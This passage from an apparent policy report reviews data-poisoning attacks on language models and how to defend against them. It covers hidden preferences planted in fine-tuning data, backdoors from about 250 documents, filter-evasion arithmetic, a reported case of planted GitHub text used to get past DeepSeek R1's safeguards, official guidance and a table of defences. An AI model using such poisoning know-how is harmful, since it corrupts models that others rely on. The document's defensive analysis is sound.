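Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences, a count that seems to include the random removal. Rewriting had a larger effect than the marginal one they describe. It cut the average by more than a third, and for one subject in the smaller model it cut the rate from 78% to 24%. For another subject the rate went up, so a developer couldn't rely on rewriting. A classifier trained on examples of the same poison eliminated only one of the four preferences in the smaller model.

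This result weakens the case for relying on filters, but it doesn't apply directly to planted web pages. The study used fine-tuning data, and in most tests every example was poisoned. The effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. For example, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. For the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share. A few comments or web pages couldn't make up that large a share of a training set. The danger is greater for a developer who downloads a ready-made set of example answers or has another model write one.

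A developer checking where training data came from needs to know who produced the answers and with which model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the model that wrote each synthetic example. They give special attention to models trained on their own output, because earlier hidden-preference attacks worked best on those models. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack also passed between models from different companies, so a rule against training a model on its own output wouldn't be enough.

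Draganov and colleagues also tried to detect the planted preference after training. When they asked the models direct questions, a judge flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger. The team recommends combining provenance records, checks of the whole dataset and audits of the finished model.

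### How accurate a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne explain why even an excellent filter might let through enough text for a backdoor:

text an attacker must plant = text that must survive ÷ share of poisoned text the filter misses

The estimate assumes that, without filtering, an attack needs 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker needs 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is only 0.0003% of the corpus.

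The filter is stronger than the small percentage makes it sound, because an attacker would now need to produce 250,000 documents instead of 250. That would deter many people, though perhaps not a government.

False alarms are the other problem. If the filter wrongly removed one clean token in every 1,000, it would discard 100 billion of them, about 350 for every poisoned token in this example. A developer could probably accept losing 0.1% of a corpus. At the 7.8% false-alarm rate of the judge in the Phantom Transfer study, the filter would discard nearly eight trillion tokens, which might include much of the unusual or valuable text.

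Developers can check whether a filter still works by slipping in samples that it should catch. Banerjee and Aarne suggest this mainly as protection against an insider who weakens the filter. The check wouldn't show how the filter performs on an attack that nobody has thought of.

They also want developers to keep their filters secret so that attackers can't practise on them. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects such as Olmo give attackers more to study, but that openness also let them measure how much planted text would get through. If a filter is secret, outsiders have to rely on the developer's claims about how well it works. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the data sources and the results of independent tests while keeping the exact filter settings private.

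### Tracing a problem after training

A provenance record can help developers explain an attack even if it doesn't stop one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the source address and collection time of each web document, along with a log of every later change. If a model starts repeating a strange claim, its developer can search for the claim and see where it came from.

They cite a case where this would be useful. In 2025, they write, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text let users get past the model's safeguards. If that is right, planted web text changed a released model. But in their short account they don't mention a test with search switched off or a comparison with a model trained without the repositories, so it doesn't establish that training caused the behaviour. DeepSeek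 could check whether the text was in its corpus if it kept such records, but showing that the text had an effect would still require a comparison.

The NSA recommends keeping these records in a signed database where people can add entries but can't change old ones. If the database fails its signature check before a training run, the developer should stop and investigate. This protects against tampering after the data is collected, but the database would still preserve a false page that the crawler collected.

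Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many such measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. They call data auditing "significantly underdeveloped". *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 94 studies, also lists provenance and traceability among the subjects that need more research.

### What official guidance asks for

The NSA guidance is advisory, and most of it is for organisations that use AI rather than the companies that train the largest models. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance.

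Its advice is most specific where the attack is well defined. Following Carlini and colleagues, it recommends checksums for lists of image links and random or delayed snapshots for Wikipedia. Its advice on general web crawls is much more limited. It advises organisations not to use crawled data they can't check properly until better infrastructure exists, and it acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe exact filtering methods.

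NSA also wants buyers to consider requiring a certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. A developer can certify that it removed the Pravda network's domains, but the certificate wouldn't cover campaigns that nobody has discovered.

Two other pieces of its advice look weaker after later experiments. The first is to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This may help with a false claim that the clean data contradicts, but Souly and colleagues found that it does little against a backdoor. The second is to treat abrupt changes in a model's performance as more likely than gradual ones to indicate an attack. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so their performance would not have changed abruptly.

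*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks and defences. It is meant to provide a common vocabulary and inform later standards, so it doesn't set requirements for developers.

### What European law makes public

The European Union requires developers to publish information about their training data, but the main aim is to help people enforce their rights, including copyright and data protection. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must publish. Developers who break the rule can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

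Developers must describe their crawlers and state when they collected the data. They must also list the largest 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list the largest 5% or 1,000 domains. A Pravda site with tens of thousands of pages might appear on the list, but a personal site with one false article almost certainly wouldn't.

Finding a domain on the list would show that a developer had used some of its content, but not which pages or how much. The template asks only for broad size ranges, not for the mix of sources. It doesn't require developers to disclose pages that a chatbot looks up while answering, unless the model also learns from them. So the summaries can help with questions about training, but not with most of the documented cases, which involved live search.

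The European Commission also recommends that developers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. Developers can decline, but their answers could be more useful than the list to someone investigating a small planted site.

Companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the tracking project mentioned earlier has since found 80 summaries. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on sale before August 2025.

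Blankvoort and colleagues grade the summaries with 242 questions, including 46 about scraped data and 17 about how developers processed their data. Even a summary with top marks could leave a reader unsure whether the developer had checked for poisoning, because the template was not written to show this.

Large developers such as Anthropic have published only general descriptions of their data cleaning. Tilde and the Allen Institute for AI have disclosed more. The large developers may have checks they haven't disclosed, but outsiders can't judge those.

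### Defences against the documented cases

In the table, "tested" means someone has published a measurement of how the defence performs, whether or not it worked. "Argued" means a published source gives reasons or an estimate but no trial. "Untested" means the defence could apply to the case, but no one seems to have published a trial. The last four rows include checks from earlier sections on package names, web domains and user ratings.

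| Defence | Case | Evidence | Result, or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksums | Replaced images on expired domains | Argued | Should block replacements, but rejected 62% of surviving CC-3M images |
| Ownership and content changes together | The same | Tested | Three alarms in CC-3M, no attack found |
| Ownership history of text sites | Old news sites with new owners | Untested | Misses sales of whole companies |
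| Random or delayed snapshots | Timed Wikipedia edits | Argued | Estimated to stop about 90%, if editors notice the edits |
| Comparing a page across crawls | Planted comments | Argued | Most new comments are honest |
| Separate treatment of comments | The same | Argued | Loses useful discussion |
| Agreement between sites | The hot-dog article and bixonimania | Untested | Copied text looks well supported |
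| Exclusion list for live search | Kremlin-aligned sites | Tested | Removed the sites, with no clear change in agreement with false claims |
| Exclusion list for training data | Pravda network | Untested | Tilde used one but did not measure its effect on the model |
| Date cut-off | Pages written for chatbots | Untested | Model knows less about recent events |
| Signed records | Hanover Institute reports | Untested | Identify the publisher, not whether a claim is true |
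| Filters and rewriting | Hidden preferences in fine-tuning data | Tested | Filters did little, and rewriting helped unevenly |
| Limiting answers to names in a registry | Invented package names | Tested | Stops missing names, but not ones an attacker has registered |
| Watch list of invented domains | Fake postal sites | Tested | Found two quickly, but the overall success rate is unknown |
| Comparing a rated answer with the user's message | Poisoned ratings | Untested | Would also remove some honest ratings |
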